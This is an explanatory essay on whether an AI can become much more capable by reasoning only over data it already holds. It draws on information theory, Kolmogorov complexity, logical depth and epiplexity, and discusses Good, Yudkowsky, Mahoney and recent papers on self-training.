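# Can an AI become much more capable by reasoning over data it already holds?

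## What is the dispute about?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. The idea was a thought experiment for most of its history, but parts of it are now engineering practice. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes how large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) revise their own drafts, train on text they produced themselves and rewrite the software around them. One disagreement about where this can lead is over how much a system can improve if it only reasons over data it already holds. Some people think it will quickly run out of things to gain, and others think it could keep improving long after that point.

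A computer that stores the number 8051 can work out, without any new information, that it equals 83 × 97. Dividing by each prime number in turn succeeds on the twenty-third try, and it is quicker to use the fact that 8051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). But if someone tosses a fair coin in another room, the computer's best guess about the result will be right only half the time, however long it computes, because nothing in its memory depends on how the coin landed.

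Most questions an AI system would need to answer to build a better one probably depend on both reasoning and facts about the world. For example, whether a new training method works depends partly on mathematics, which requires no new observations, and partly on what people have written and how particular chips behave.

### Information, knowledge and capability

People on both sides slide between three words, and a good deal of the confusion starts there.

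*Information*, in the technical sense, measures in bits how much the contents of a memory reduce uncertainty about something else. The result of the coin toss is one bit, and the computer has no information about it. The number 8051 completely determines its factors, so a computer that has just found them has gained zero bits. But it has gained *knowledge*, meaning what the system can use now. *Capability* is the set of tasks the system actually completes.

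The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so someone who has only read the rules already has full information about those moves. But they know almost none of them and will lose to an experienced player. A laboratory can also gain information without gaining capability, for example by recording a year of sensor readings and never looking at them.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws a similar line between information and knowledge. A fixed computation cannot create information about an outside mechanism from nothing, but further computation can improve access to information that the inputs already contain. Observation, intervention and independent verification add new information. According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement is not near without a different kind of model-building, so the distinction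 is not just an argument made to suit optimists.

### From Good to seed AI

The idea predates any machine that could try it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The classic statement came from the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine far better than any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. The present dispute is about whether designing machines is purely a matter of intellect. If it is, a sufficiently clever designer can do it by thought alone,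 but if it also takes trying things out, cleverness is not enough.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a design goal. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, a process of roughly constant intelligence works on a growing stock of material. For example, human culture accumulates faster and faster while the brains that produce it stay the same. In the strong kind, additions to the stock make the improving process itself more intelligent.

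The claim that introspection could be enough to make an AI much more capable goes back to Yudkowsky's picture of a program that reads and rewrites its own source code. Introspection here means a system's examination of its own stored data, outputs, reasoning or design. Yudkowsky was more cautious, expecting a young seed AI to work on small parts of itself, guided by clear performance measures that its programmers supplied. He also ruled out relying on exponential growth from an unintelligent core. The programmers' measures are an outside check, meaning something that can reject a system's output regardless of the system's own assessment, so relying on them goes beyond introspection.

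*Lossy self-improvement*, a later essay from the language-model newsletter Interconnects, lists three assumptions in the loop: that it is closed, so that models can keep producing better models; that each round yields bigger gains than the last; and that no friction builds up along the way. The dispute about data is mostly about the first assumption.

### How a language model learns

Yudkowsky wrote before language models, which differ from his seed AI in an important way. A language model's skill is stored in its *weights* rather than in the comparatively short program that runs it. The weights are billions of numbers that determine how the model uses the text it is given to predict what comes next.

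Training sets those numbers. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, and a procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer might be a program that runs the model's code, a person, or another model.

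*Synthetic data* are training data produced by a model or program rather than recorded from people or the world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article on the present dispute, describes the simplest way to make and use them. An AI generates many mathematics problems with answers, keeps those whose answers pass a check, and the next model is trained on them. This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. AI companies still buy data from outside, and Transformer reports that their spending on it has risen to billions of dollars a year.

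For a language model, "the data a system already holds" can mean the archive of text on disk or whatever the weights retain of that text. The archive contains a good deal that the weights do not, and a system with access to both can reread the archive.

### What a self-improving system may draw on

It helps to ask of any proposed route to self-improvement where its material comes from. There are five places.

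1. *Stored data*: the archive and the weights.
2. *The system's own outputs and judgements*: the essays, proofs and programs it writes, and its opinion of them.
3. *Fixed rules or checkers*: the rules of chess, a proof checker, a set of tests that a program must pass. None of these brings news of the world, but none of them can be talked round either.
4. *Measurements of its own training runs*: the system changes a learning method, trains a small model with it, and records the error rate and the time taken.
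5. *New observations of the world*: fresh human writing, laboratory results, the reactions of users.

An AI relies on introspection alone if it uses only its stored data and its own outputs and judgements. Such a system is *closed* in the strict sense, meaning it receives computing time but no new observations or judgements from outside.

The items in the middle of the list are harder to classify. A proof checker is a short deterministic program, so the proof and the checker's code already determine its verdict, which adds no information in the technical sense. The checker is useful because it will reject a bad proof that the system has wrongly accepted. A training run is also a computation, and its final error rate follows in principle from the code, the data and the starting numbers, but in practice nobody can find that rate without doing the run. The time the run takes is a physical fact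 about particular chips, so measuring it is a small observation of the world.

Many disagreements, perhaps most, are about which of these sources a system may use, but this is hard to see because papers define "closed" differently. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, defines a closed system as one without inputs or outputs, yet his worked example includes a proof checker within the system. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a self-training loop information-closed only when it has no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment and no fixed verifier independent of the model's current state. Schaul's example would not qualify, because its proof checker is such a verifier. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no human reviews it, so a robot laboratory running its own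 experiments could qualify even while it continually takes in new facts.

The difference between a system's own judgement and a fixed standard shows up in practice. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion* reports on a model trained as a judge, which in one variant had to infer the marking criteria from the conversation. Its judgements got worse as its inferred criteria drifted, even though the answers it was judging stayed the same. Chen and colleagues find something similar across their survey. They rank the signals that guide self-improvement from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom, and researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with the higher-ranked signals. This is a reading of a very young literature (74% of the papers date from 2026), but it suggests that the third source accounts for much of the improvement in results labelled "self-improvement".

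### Is better data self-improvement?

People also disagree about whether acquiring data counts as self-improvement. One can argue that it does not, because an AI that adopts a better algorithm or moves to faster hardware changes itself, while an AI that replaces its data with better data changes only the material it works with. Data about the world also come from outside the AI by definition, with a few exceptions, such as an AI that learns some physics by measuring its own circuits.

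The reply is that a system is hard to separate from its data when its skill comes from training on that data. When a language model trains on new text, its weights change, and the model is little more than its weights. Similarly, people who teach themselves economics start with a vague sense of what they are missing, read, and use what they have read to choose the next book. Some of them end up publishing in the field. Most of us would call that self-improvement, even though other people wrote every book. An AI can also generate its own data. A program that plays millions of games of chess against itself and remembers which strategies won has built up a large stock of data without observing anything beyond the rules. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, classes synthetic data as software, alongside training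 algorithms, so an AI that makes better data is improving its software.

Under the narrow definition, showing that an AI needs new observations shows that it cannot improve itself. Under the broad definition, which this section opened with, the same finding shows only that it cannot improve itself in isolation. An AI that designs experiments, has them carried out and trains its successor on the results is engaged in recursive self-improvement, but not in introspection. Two people could agree about everything such a system does and still disagree about whether AI can improve itself.

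### The two positions at their strongest

A theorem supports the sceptical case. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly generates training data from its current weights and trains on them. Each round uses only what the model inherited from the round before. The data-processing inequality says that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source, so the loop produces no new information about its target. This holds for every algorithm of that form, and only a signal from outside, such as external data or verification against the truth, lifts the restriction. However, the theorem measures information in bits, while the paper describes the target as a capability the model is trying to acquire. This difference doesn't matter for targets like a coin toss, but the dispute may depend entirely on it for targets like factoring.

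A more practical version of the argument does not rely on theorems. Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, told Transformer that AI research draws on many skills that each take real-world experience to learn. Much of the relevant data does not exist yet, because people have not written down what they know or nobody has run the studies that would produce it. The writer Kevin Kelly calls ignoring this "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can substitute for doing the experiment.

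The optimistic case starts from the claim that people have worked out only a little of what existing knowledge implies. Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if its feedback is informative and stays aligned with the real goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough computing capacity. He asks the reader to imagine what a circle of philosophers might have produced by now if they had deliberated undisturbed for millennia. In his more concrete example, an agent writes mathematical proofs, a checker accepts or rejects them, and the agent earns a reward for each newly verified proof of a statement on a list. The agent can also add intermediate results of its own to a second list and build on them, until it eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty of getting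 good feedback. The philosophers have no proof checker, so it's much less clear that they would converge on anything true.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a different optimistic argument, in which AI systems inside a data centre would first discover a learning method that needs far fewer examples, then collect the modest amount of real-world data that method requires. Learning methods transfer between subjects much better than trained skills do. For example, a network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the same method has been used to train networks that mastered each game. On this view, AI would still need outside data, which would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

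These positions conflict less than their slogans suggest. The theorem rules out gaining information from nowhere, but neither Schaul's argument nor Forethought's requires that. They disagree about how much of the knowledge needed to build better AI can be worked out from existing data, like the factors of 8051, how much has to be observed, like the coin, and how long those observations would take. Transformer reports that one camp's timeline is months and the other's is years or decades, though both expect new discoveries to be necessary. Even Forethought allows that automating AI research in the first place may require better data on what researchers do all day, possibly from recordings of their screens.

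## Do the laws of information rule out learning from data already held?

The sceptical theorem is about how much one thing reveals about another, so stating it requires a measure of uncertainty, which Claude Shannon supplied in 1948. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits of information, and the *entropy* H of an uncertain quantity is the average of this over its possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict.

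The *mutual information* between two quantities, W and X, is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. It is written I(W;X) = H(W) − H(W|X), where H(W) is the initial uncertainty about W and H(W|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and sends a report of the result that is wrong 10% of the time. Before reading the report, the recipient has one bit of uncertainty. Afterward, they are 90% confident in one side, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the report carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

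### The data-processing inequality

If W produces X, and someone processes X into Y with no further contact with W, then I(W;Y), the information Y carries about W, is at most I(W;X). A person who holds both X and Y knows no more about W than a person who holds only X, since Y was made from X and perhaps some randomness unrelated to W. A person who holds only Y can't know more than the person who holds both.

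So the recipient can copy the report a thousand times, translate it, or train a neural network on it, and the output will still carry at most 0.53 bits about the coin. Their best guess will still be right 90% of the time. A report from a second observer, whose errors are equally frequent but independent, would raise the total to 0.74 bits.

The inequality applies to everything the recipient holds, taken together. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* states it with background knowledge included. Suppose the observer gets the result wrong exactly when the lights are off, and the recipient finds an old log of the lights. The log alone carries zero bits about the coin and the report alone carries 0.53, but the two together carry the full bit. A large archive may hold many such pairs that nobody has combined, and the inequality allows a recipient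 to learn by combining them.

### Description length

Shannon's measure of information applies only to uncertainty that can be described with probabilities. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, in his theory, an object that isn't random contains no information. The factors of 8051 aren't random, so a theorem about mutual information can't express what a computer gains by finding them.

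Sceptics therefore also draw on a theory that deals with individual objects. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, whatever x is, and no program can calculate K(x) for every x.

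The counterpart of the data-processing inequality is K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. To produce f(x), one can combine the shortest program for x, the program for f, and a few instructions (the constant c) that feed one into the other. Training a language model is such a procedure. The weights fill a very large file, but if training is deterministic, their complexity is at most that of the archive, the training code and the starting numbers combined, plus c.

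Leonid Levin, one of the founders of this theory, extended the result to what one object reveals about another. *Forbidden Information*, a later paper of his, defines the mutual information of two objects as K(a) + K(b) − K(a,b), the number of bits saved by describing them together. Under Levin's non-growth results, computing on a cannot raise its information about b by more than a constant that depends on the program. Random choices can add more only by luck, and the chance falls quickly as the gain grows. For example, the chance of guessing twenty coin tosses correctly is about one in a million. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) also covers infinite sequences. One consequence is that if programs can convert two sequences into each other, both carry the same information about everything else, up to a constant. By this measure, an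 AI gains practically no information by rewriting its archive in a better format if it can still convert it back.

### A bound on closed self-modification

Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, applied this reasoning to self-improvement. In June 2008, in a post titled *Is there a model for RSI?*, he asked a mailing list for a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He excluded genetic algorithms, where an external fitness function does the selecting, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve. The agents, he wrote, "have to figure it out for themselves." Three months later he posted an answer in a draft paper, *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*.

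*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes how Mahoney defines recursive self-improvement. A goal is a function that assigns a score to a program's output, and one program improves on another if it scores better for the time it has run. A program is recursively self-improving if it outputs a successor that improves on it, the successor does the same, and so on forever. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program in such a sequence grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

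The derivation takes a few lines. A closed system receives nothing from outside, so its first program and the number of steps n completely determine its state after n steps. "Run this program for n steps" is therefore a full description of that state, which gives

K(state after n steps) ≤ K(first program) + K(n) + c.

Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. For n = 10³⁰ that is 100 digits and roughly 13 more. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need more than 30,000 years to take that many steps, and it would have added about as many bits as fourteen characters of text contain. The same argument works if n counts successive versions of the program instead of steps. Yampolskiy takes the result to imply that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice.

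For a language model, though, the "first program" includes everything the system holds at the start. If that is an archive of several terabytes, the starting complexity may be trillions of bits. The bound limits growth beyond that starting point. The weights retain only part of the archive, so they could take in much more of it without bringing the system near the limit.

The bound also applies to far more than self-improvement. In *A model of RSI*, a reply on the same mailing list, Denis (2008) objected that a program has no substantial boundary between its code and its data, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion. Mahoney agreed, writing that under his definitions a self-improving program is no different from a simple program with a goal whose output would get better if it ran longer. This concession weakens the argument considerably. If the bound covers every closed computation, it assigns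 the same hundred or so bits to a program that counts upwards for a century and to one that proves theorems for a century, so description length doesn't measure the difference between them.

### Chaitin's limit

Gregory Chaitin's 1974 incompleteness theorem also limits what a reasoner can prove about complexity. For any consistent formal system (a set of axioms with rules of proof), there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L.

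The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove a statement of the form "K(x) > L" for some L much larger than the length of the system's description. Then a program could list all the system's proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes such a statement, and print its string x. That program needs only the axioms, the number L and a search loop, so it is shorter than L bits. But the system has proved that no program that short can print x.

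Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while frontier AI models encode terabytes. An AI reasoning from fixed axioms could therefore never prove that its successor has a complexity of a million bits, even if it does. This would be a serious obstacle to introspection if the AI had to certify its progress by measuring complexity. But human mathematicians working from fixed axioms face the same limit. If they toss a coin a million times, they can be almost certain that the resulting string has a complexity of nearly a million bits, but they can't prove it. The theorem also doesn't stop an AI from proving that a successor gives the same answers in half the steps, and I think anyone building AI systems would value that proof at least as much as a proof of complexity.

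### From description length to skill

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a forum post, quotes a Twitter thread arguing that no program can produce a more intelligent one. The thread defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions. It claims that a program with better predictions must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity, and that no program can output something more complex than itself. The argument fails at the first claim, though the second is true up to a constant.

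One commenter on the post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of lunar gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is shorter and predicts better. The post makes the more general point that ideal reasoning may have a short description, while a flawed reasoner needs a long one because it has to specify exactly how the reasoner goes wrong in each case.

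Chess shows that a skill can have low complexity and still be out of practical reach. A program for perfect play fits in a few pages. It lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, choosing at each position the best move for the player whose turn it is. The rules force every game to end, so the search would finish. But if a typical position offers thirty legal moves and a typical game lasts eighty turns, counting both sides, there are about 10¹¹⁸ lines to examine. A machine that examined a billion billion lines per second would need around 10¹⁰⁰ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

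Suppose someone could finish the search and store the best move for every position in a table. The table would play perfectly and at once. Its Kolmogorov complexity would exceed that of the few pages of code by at most a small constant, because the code generates it. A player who swapped the code for the table would gain all the practical skill there is in chess but essentially no bits of complexity. A program that picks legal moves at random is about as long as the perfect one but plays badly. Adding a list of a million random numbers to it would raise its complexity by several million bits without improving its play.

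In another message, *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney asked whether a simpler program could make up for having less knowledge by brute-force computation. In the chess example it can in principle, but it would take far too long to run. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it does not distinguish between a computation that takes a second and one that takes trillions of years. Finzi and colleagues conclude that when people call AlphaZero's chess insights new, they do not mean new information in either Shannon's sense or the algorithmic sense. They propose *epiplexity*, a measure of what a reasoner with limited computing time can learn from data, to capture what those two measures miss.

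Yudkowsky gives an extreme example in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagines a 400-bit program that specifies some laws of physics and runs until its simulated universe contains a civilisation spread over many galaxies, with mathematicians far beyond ours. By definition, the whole civilisation has a complexity of about 400 bits. A single human brain has far more, because picking it out from all possible brains takes a long description. The example needs more computing power than anything in our universe could supply, so it gives no reason to expect much from a closed system in a data centre. But it does show that the theorem isn't what would limit such a system.

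### Where complexity does limit prediction

There is some link between complexity and ability. Another comment on *Contra Anton* cites a 2006 result by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must have roughly that complexity itself. This is because, for any predictor, one can construct a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts, and that sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor. Similarly, a program that can correctly decide whether each program up to some size eventually halts must be about that size or larger.

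A closed system can't get past this limit, because its complexity hardly grows. But solving all problems up to size N requires a complexity of about N, and Yudkowsky points out that people wrongly infer the converse, that raising a system's complexity lets it solve more problems. He notes that "swallowing a bucket of random bits will increase your Kolmogorov complexity too." He adds that real programs come nowhere near the limit. He would be astonished by a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with 500 internal states that settled the question even for all machines of up to 50 states. Legg's bound also concerns a guarantee of predicting every possible sequence, including ones built to defeat the predictor. Designing a better training method doesn't normally involve sequences of that kind.

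Opening the system to new data would do little to lift this limit. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, proposed as a postulate that sequences generated by physical processes share almost no information with sequences that a mathematical property specifies but no program can compute. The list of which programs halt is one such sequence, and if Levin is right, observing the world will not reveal it. Yudkowsky argues similarly that a light in the sky that flashed the correct answers would be useless to anyone who had no independent reason to trust it. He also claims that a closed mind with unlimited memory could learn all the mathematics an open one could, by writing out every experience it might have had. This is much less convincing when memory and time are limited, because reading a proof that took someone else ten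 years to find saves those ten years.

Yampolskiy reports another argument, which doesn't mention bits. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, then the original could solve it too, with the rewriting as part of its solution, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, an agent that can build a more intelligent agent was already that intelligent. Yudkowsky compares this to saying that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". Here "can solve" means "would solve eventually, by whatever route", and in that sense a chess beginner with unlimited patience can already beat everyone. But people who fear or hope for recursive self-improvement care about what a system can do this year.

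### What the theorems leave open

A limit on information doesn't determine how a model's test scores will change. *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, which applies the data-processing inequality to self-training, reports a run in which a small language model wrote its own mathematics questions and trained on the answers it gave most often. Over 15 rounds, its accuracy on held-out problems rose until round 4 and then declined. The inequality applied in every round, but it allowed the rise and didn't require the decline, since it would also have allowed accuracy to stay level. Explaining either change requires knowing how training changed the model's answers.

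I find it telling that *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors*, a sceptical paper, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that an objection based only on conservation of information can't be used to choose between a theorem prover, a statistical model and a program that searches for causes if all of them work from the same evidence, because they all obey the same law. The paper's case against an imminent intelligence explosion rests on other grounds, mainly the lack of an independent standard for what counts as better.

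The theorems do count against the idea that closed self-improvement could supply facts on which the stored data have no bearing. Chen and colleagues conclude that a system's ability to revise itself internally supports calling it "recursively self-improving" but not "unboundedly self-improving." But bounded improvement can still be large. Yampolskiy collected all the limits he could find and thought that we are probably very far from them, and that a system approaching them would still look superintelligent to us.

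How far a system could get depends on how much information its data contain about what it needs to know. The report of the coin toss contains 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much an archive of human writing contains about, for example, which training method will work best, and the data-processing inequality doesn't help find one.

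## How can computation bring out what the data already contain?

The conclusion of a valid argument never contains more information than its premises, yet people learn things from proofs. Around 1970 the logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. He was responding to a theory by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap that measures the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. A valid conclusion rules out no possibilities that the premises left open, so by this measure a mathematical proof adds no information. Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures give much the same answer.

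Hintikka proposed measuring information relative to what the reasoner has noticed so far. The printed digits in a sudoku already determine its only solution, but someone starting the puzzle can't yet rule out many other ways of filling the grid. As each deduction rules out some of these, the solver gains what Hintikka called *surface information*. *Depth information* counts only the possibilities that no deduction could rule out, so no proof can increase it.

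By Hintikka's measure, solving a sudoku adds no information. An argument adds information under this measure only when it introduces new objects, as a geometry proof does when it adds a line to the figure. A sudoku needs only reasoning with "and", "or" and "not", which he treated as uninformative. But such reasoning can be extremely hard. A puzzle with 100 yes-or-no unknowns has about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one. Much faster methods exist for many such puzzles, but nobody has found one that is fast on all of them.

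In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, defined the *logical depth* of an object as the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to produce it. His example was a table of the positions of the Moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the calculation. A string of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program just prints it. The table of perfect chess moves from the previous section has low complexity and enormous depth. Bennett also showed that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, so a closed system can accumulate depth, but only slowly.

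Depth measures how much computation it takes to produce something, though, regardless of whether the result is useful. A million-digit file made by scrambling a short text a trillion times would also be deep if there were no faster way to produce it, even though nobody would want the file.

### Searching on a budget

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* works through a small case in which one can calculate exactly what a limited search yields. One of n boxes contains a mark, each box is equally likely to be the one, and a searcher opens b of them. The full row of boxes determines the position of the mark, which is worth log₂ n bits. On average, the searcher learns

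log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits.

With eight boxes, the mark's position carries 3 bits of information. A searcher who opens four boxes finds the mark half the time and gains all 3 bits. Otherwise, they narrow it down to the other four boxes and gain 1 bit, so the average gain is 2 bits. Opening one box gives 0.54 bits on average, and opening seven gives all 3, because if all seven are empty the mark must be in the eighth. The contents of the boxes never change, and the limit set by the data-processing inequality stays at 3 bits.

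This example limits how many boxes the searcher opens, not how long they think. It fits an AI that hasn't finished reading its archive, but the harder case is an AI that has read everything and not yet worked out what follows from it. In the 8051 example, suppose a computer knows that the number is the product of two different primes and has no better method than trial division. The smaller factor must be one of the 24 primes below 90. If the computer treats them as equally likely, finding the factor provides 4.6 bits of information, and testing twelve of the primes would provide 2.8 bits on average. The computer can gain this information only because the probabilities describe how far a particular reasoner has got.

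The paper generalises the example by defining the *accessible information* under a budget as the most mutual information with the target that the output of any procedure within the budget can have. Accessible information never falls as the budget grows, and it can't exceed the information in the data and background knowledge. A procedure that copied the data to its output would preserve all the mutual information, so the definition admits only outputs of the kind the task requires, such as a prediction or a decision. The definition also refers to the best procedure that would fit the budget, even if nobody knows that procedure, whereas an AI looking for a better training method can only use the procedures it knows or can find.

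### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020), Yilun Xu and colleagues instead define information relative to a fixed family of predictors, for example all those of a certain size. The usable information in some data is how much the family's best prediction of a target improves, in bits, when the predictors have access to the data.

For example, suppose a table has two columns of random zeros and ones, the target is 1 whenever the two entries in a row differ, and the family contains only predictors that read a single column. Neither column alone helps predict the target, so the usable information is zero. Adding a third column that records whether the first two entries differ raises the usable information to one bit per row, because a predictor that reads it can predict the target perfectly. Yet the new column contains nothing that wasn't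 already in the table. The data-processing inequality rules out such a rise in mutual information, but not in usable information. Decrypting a message has the same effect on a larger scale.

Finzi and colleagues object that this approach limits how long a predictor may run but doesn't account for how long it takes to find one. The family may include an excellent predictor that no feasible amount of training would find. Usable information also measures only how predictable something has become, not how much the predictor had to learn to predict it.

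### Splitting data into structure and noise

Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, measures how much there is to learn. It starts from a way of describing data in two parts. The first part is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible version of the data X. The second part is the data themselves, encoded so that whatever P considers likely gets a short code, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, one takes the program that minimises the average total:

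length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The length of that program is the epiplexity, S. The average length of the second part is the *time-bounded entropy*, H, which is the part of the data that still looks random to an observer with that much time.

A program of perhaps a hundred bits can state the bias of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Describing a million tosses then takes about 470,000 more bits, so nearly all of the description is noise. The alternating string 010101… takes only a tiny program to describe and leaves no noise. Data have high epiplexity only if they contain regularities that take a long program to state and that shorten the rest of the description by more than they lengthen the program.

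The amount of structure in data depends on how much time the observer has to compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post explaining the measure, gives the example of all the theorems that the proof-checking program Lean would accept. A very short program can list them by going through every possible string of symbols and keeping the ones that pass, so the theorems have almost no structure for an observer with unlimited time. A predictor with limited time can't do this. It will probably do better by storing common lemmas and patterns of argument, which requires a longer program, so the same theorems have a great deal of structure for it.

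### What the theorems establish

The main theorem about computation creating information concerns *pseudorandom generators*. These are programs that stretch a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast test can tell from coin tosses, except with a tiny advantage ε. The seed determines the output, so the output's Shannon entropy is only k bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is at least n − 2 − nε for an observer limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length). If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits, such an observer faces almost a million bits of uncertainty.

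The proof turns a good predictor into a test. Suppose a fast program could encode the generator's output in t fewer bits than its length. At most one string in 2ᵗ can have such a short code, so a truly random string would rarely have one. Checking for a short code would therefore distinguish the generator's output from truly random strings, which by definition no fast test can do. Cryptographers widely believe that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

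This shows that deterministic processing can increase information for a limited observer. However, the information the generator adds is noise. The same theorem bounds the epiplexity of its output by a small constant plus nε, which is close to nothing. An AI that ran such a generator would have a much larger file but would be no better at predicting anything.

A related result shows that if a short, fast program can undo the processing, the total of structure and noise hardly grows. Reformatting an archive therefore adds almost nothing by this measure too. Finzi and colleagues conclude that people who want interesting synthetic data should choose processes that are hard to reverse.

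The theorem about structure is much weaker. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. For a trillion bits of data, that is at least about 40 bits. The true figure could be far higher, but the proof doesn't identify any data for which it is. The data in the proof also come from a function with a secret key built into it, and the key is longer than the structure the theorem guarantees. So the theorem doesn't show that computation can produce structure that wasn't there at the start, and the evidence for that claim comes from experiments.

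### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs for the best one, so the experiments use neural networks. A network's *loss* is the average number of bits it uses to encode each token (a word, piece of a word or other symbol). The loss falls as the network's predictions improve.

Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each token in turn using the network's current predictions, and both train their networks on that token before moving to the next. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the same trained network as the sender. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the data with the finished network, is an estimate of the information in the network. On a graph of loss against tokens seen, this estimate is the area between the curve and its final level.

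If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. If it makes the same drop within the first 10,000 tokens and then stays flat, the area is only 10,000 bits, because there was little to learn. If the loss never falls, the area is zero.

Finzi and colleagues point out that the calculation subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result isn't itself a bound, and that the program it implies may not run within the time limit. Their more rigorous method, in which one network learns by imitating another, typically takes two to ten times as long. Its estimates are usually several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method gives a signal that takes little compute and could directly guide training on each batch.

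### Three rules for a row of cells

The central experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, every cell holds 0 or 1, and at each step a cell's new value depends on its current value and its two neighbours' values. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues ran rules 15, 30 and 54 for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the last row from the first, and estimated the structure and noise in 100 million tokens of last rows. In each case the rule and the first row determine the last row, so once those two are known, the last row has zero bits of information in Shannon's theory.

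Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so an even number of steps only shifts the pattern along the row. The networks' loss fell quickly to its lowest level, so they found little noise and little structure. Under rule 30 the rows look chaotic, and the loss did not fall, so the networks found only noise. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. The loss kept falling slowly as the networks used more computing, which indicates a lot of structure and a moderate amount of noise. The three programs are almost identical and take equally long to run, so the amount of computation they use is a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from the resulting data.

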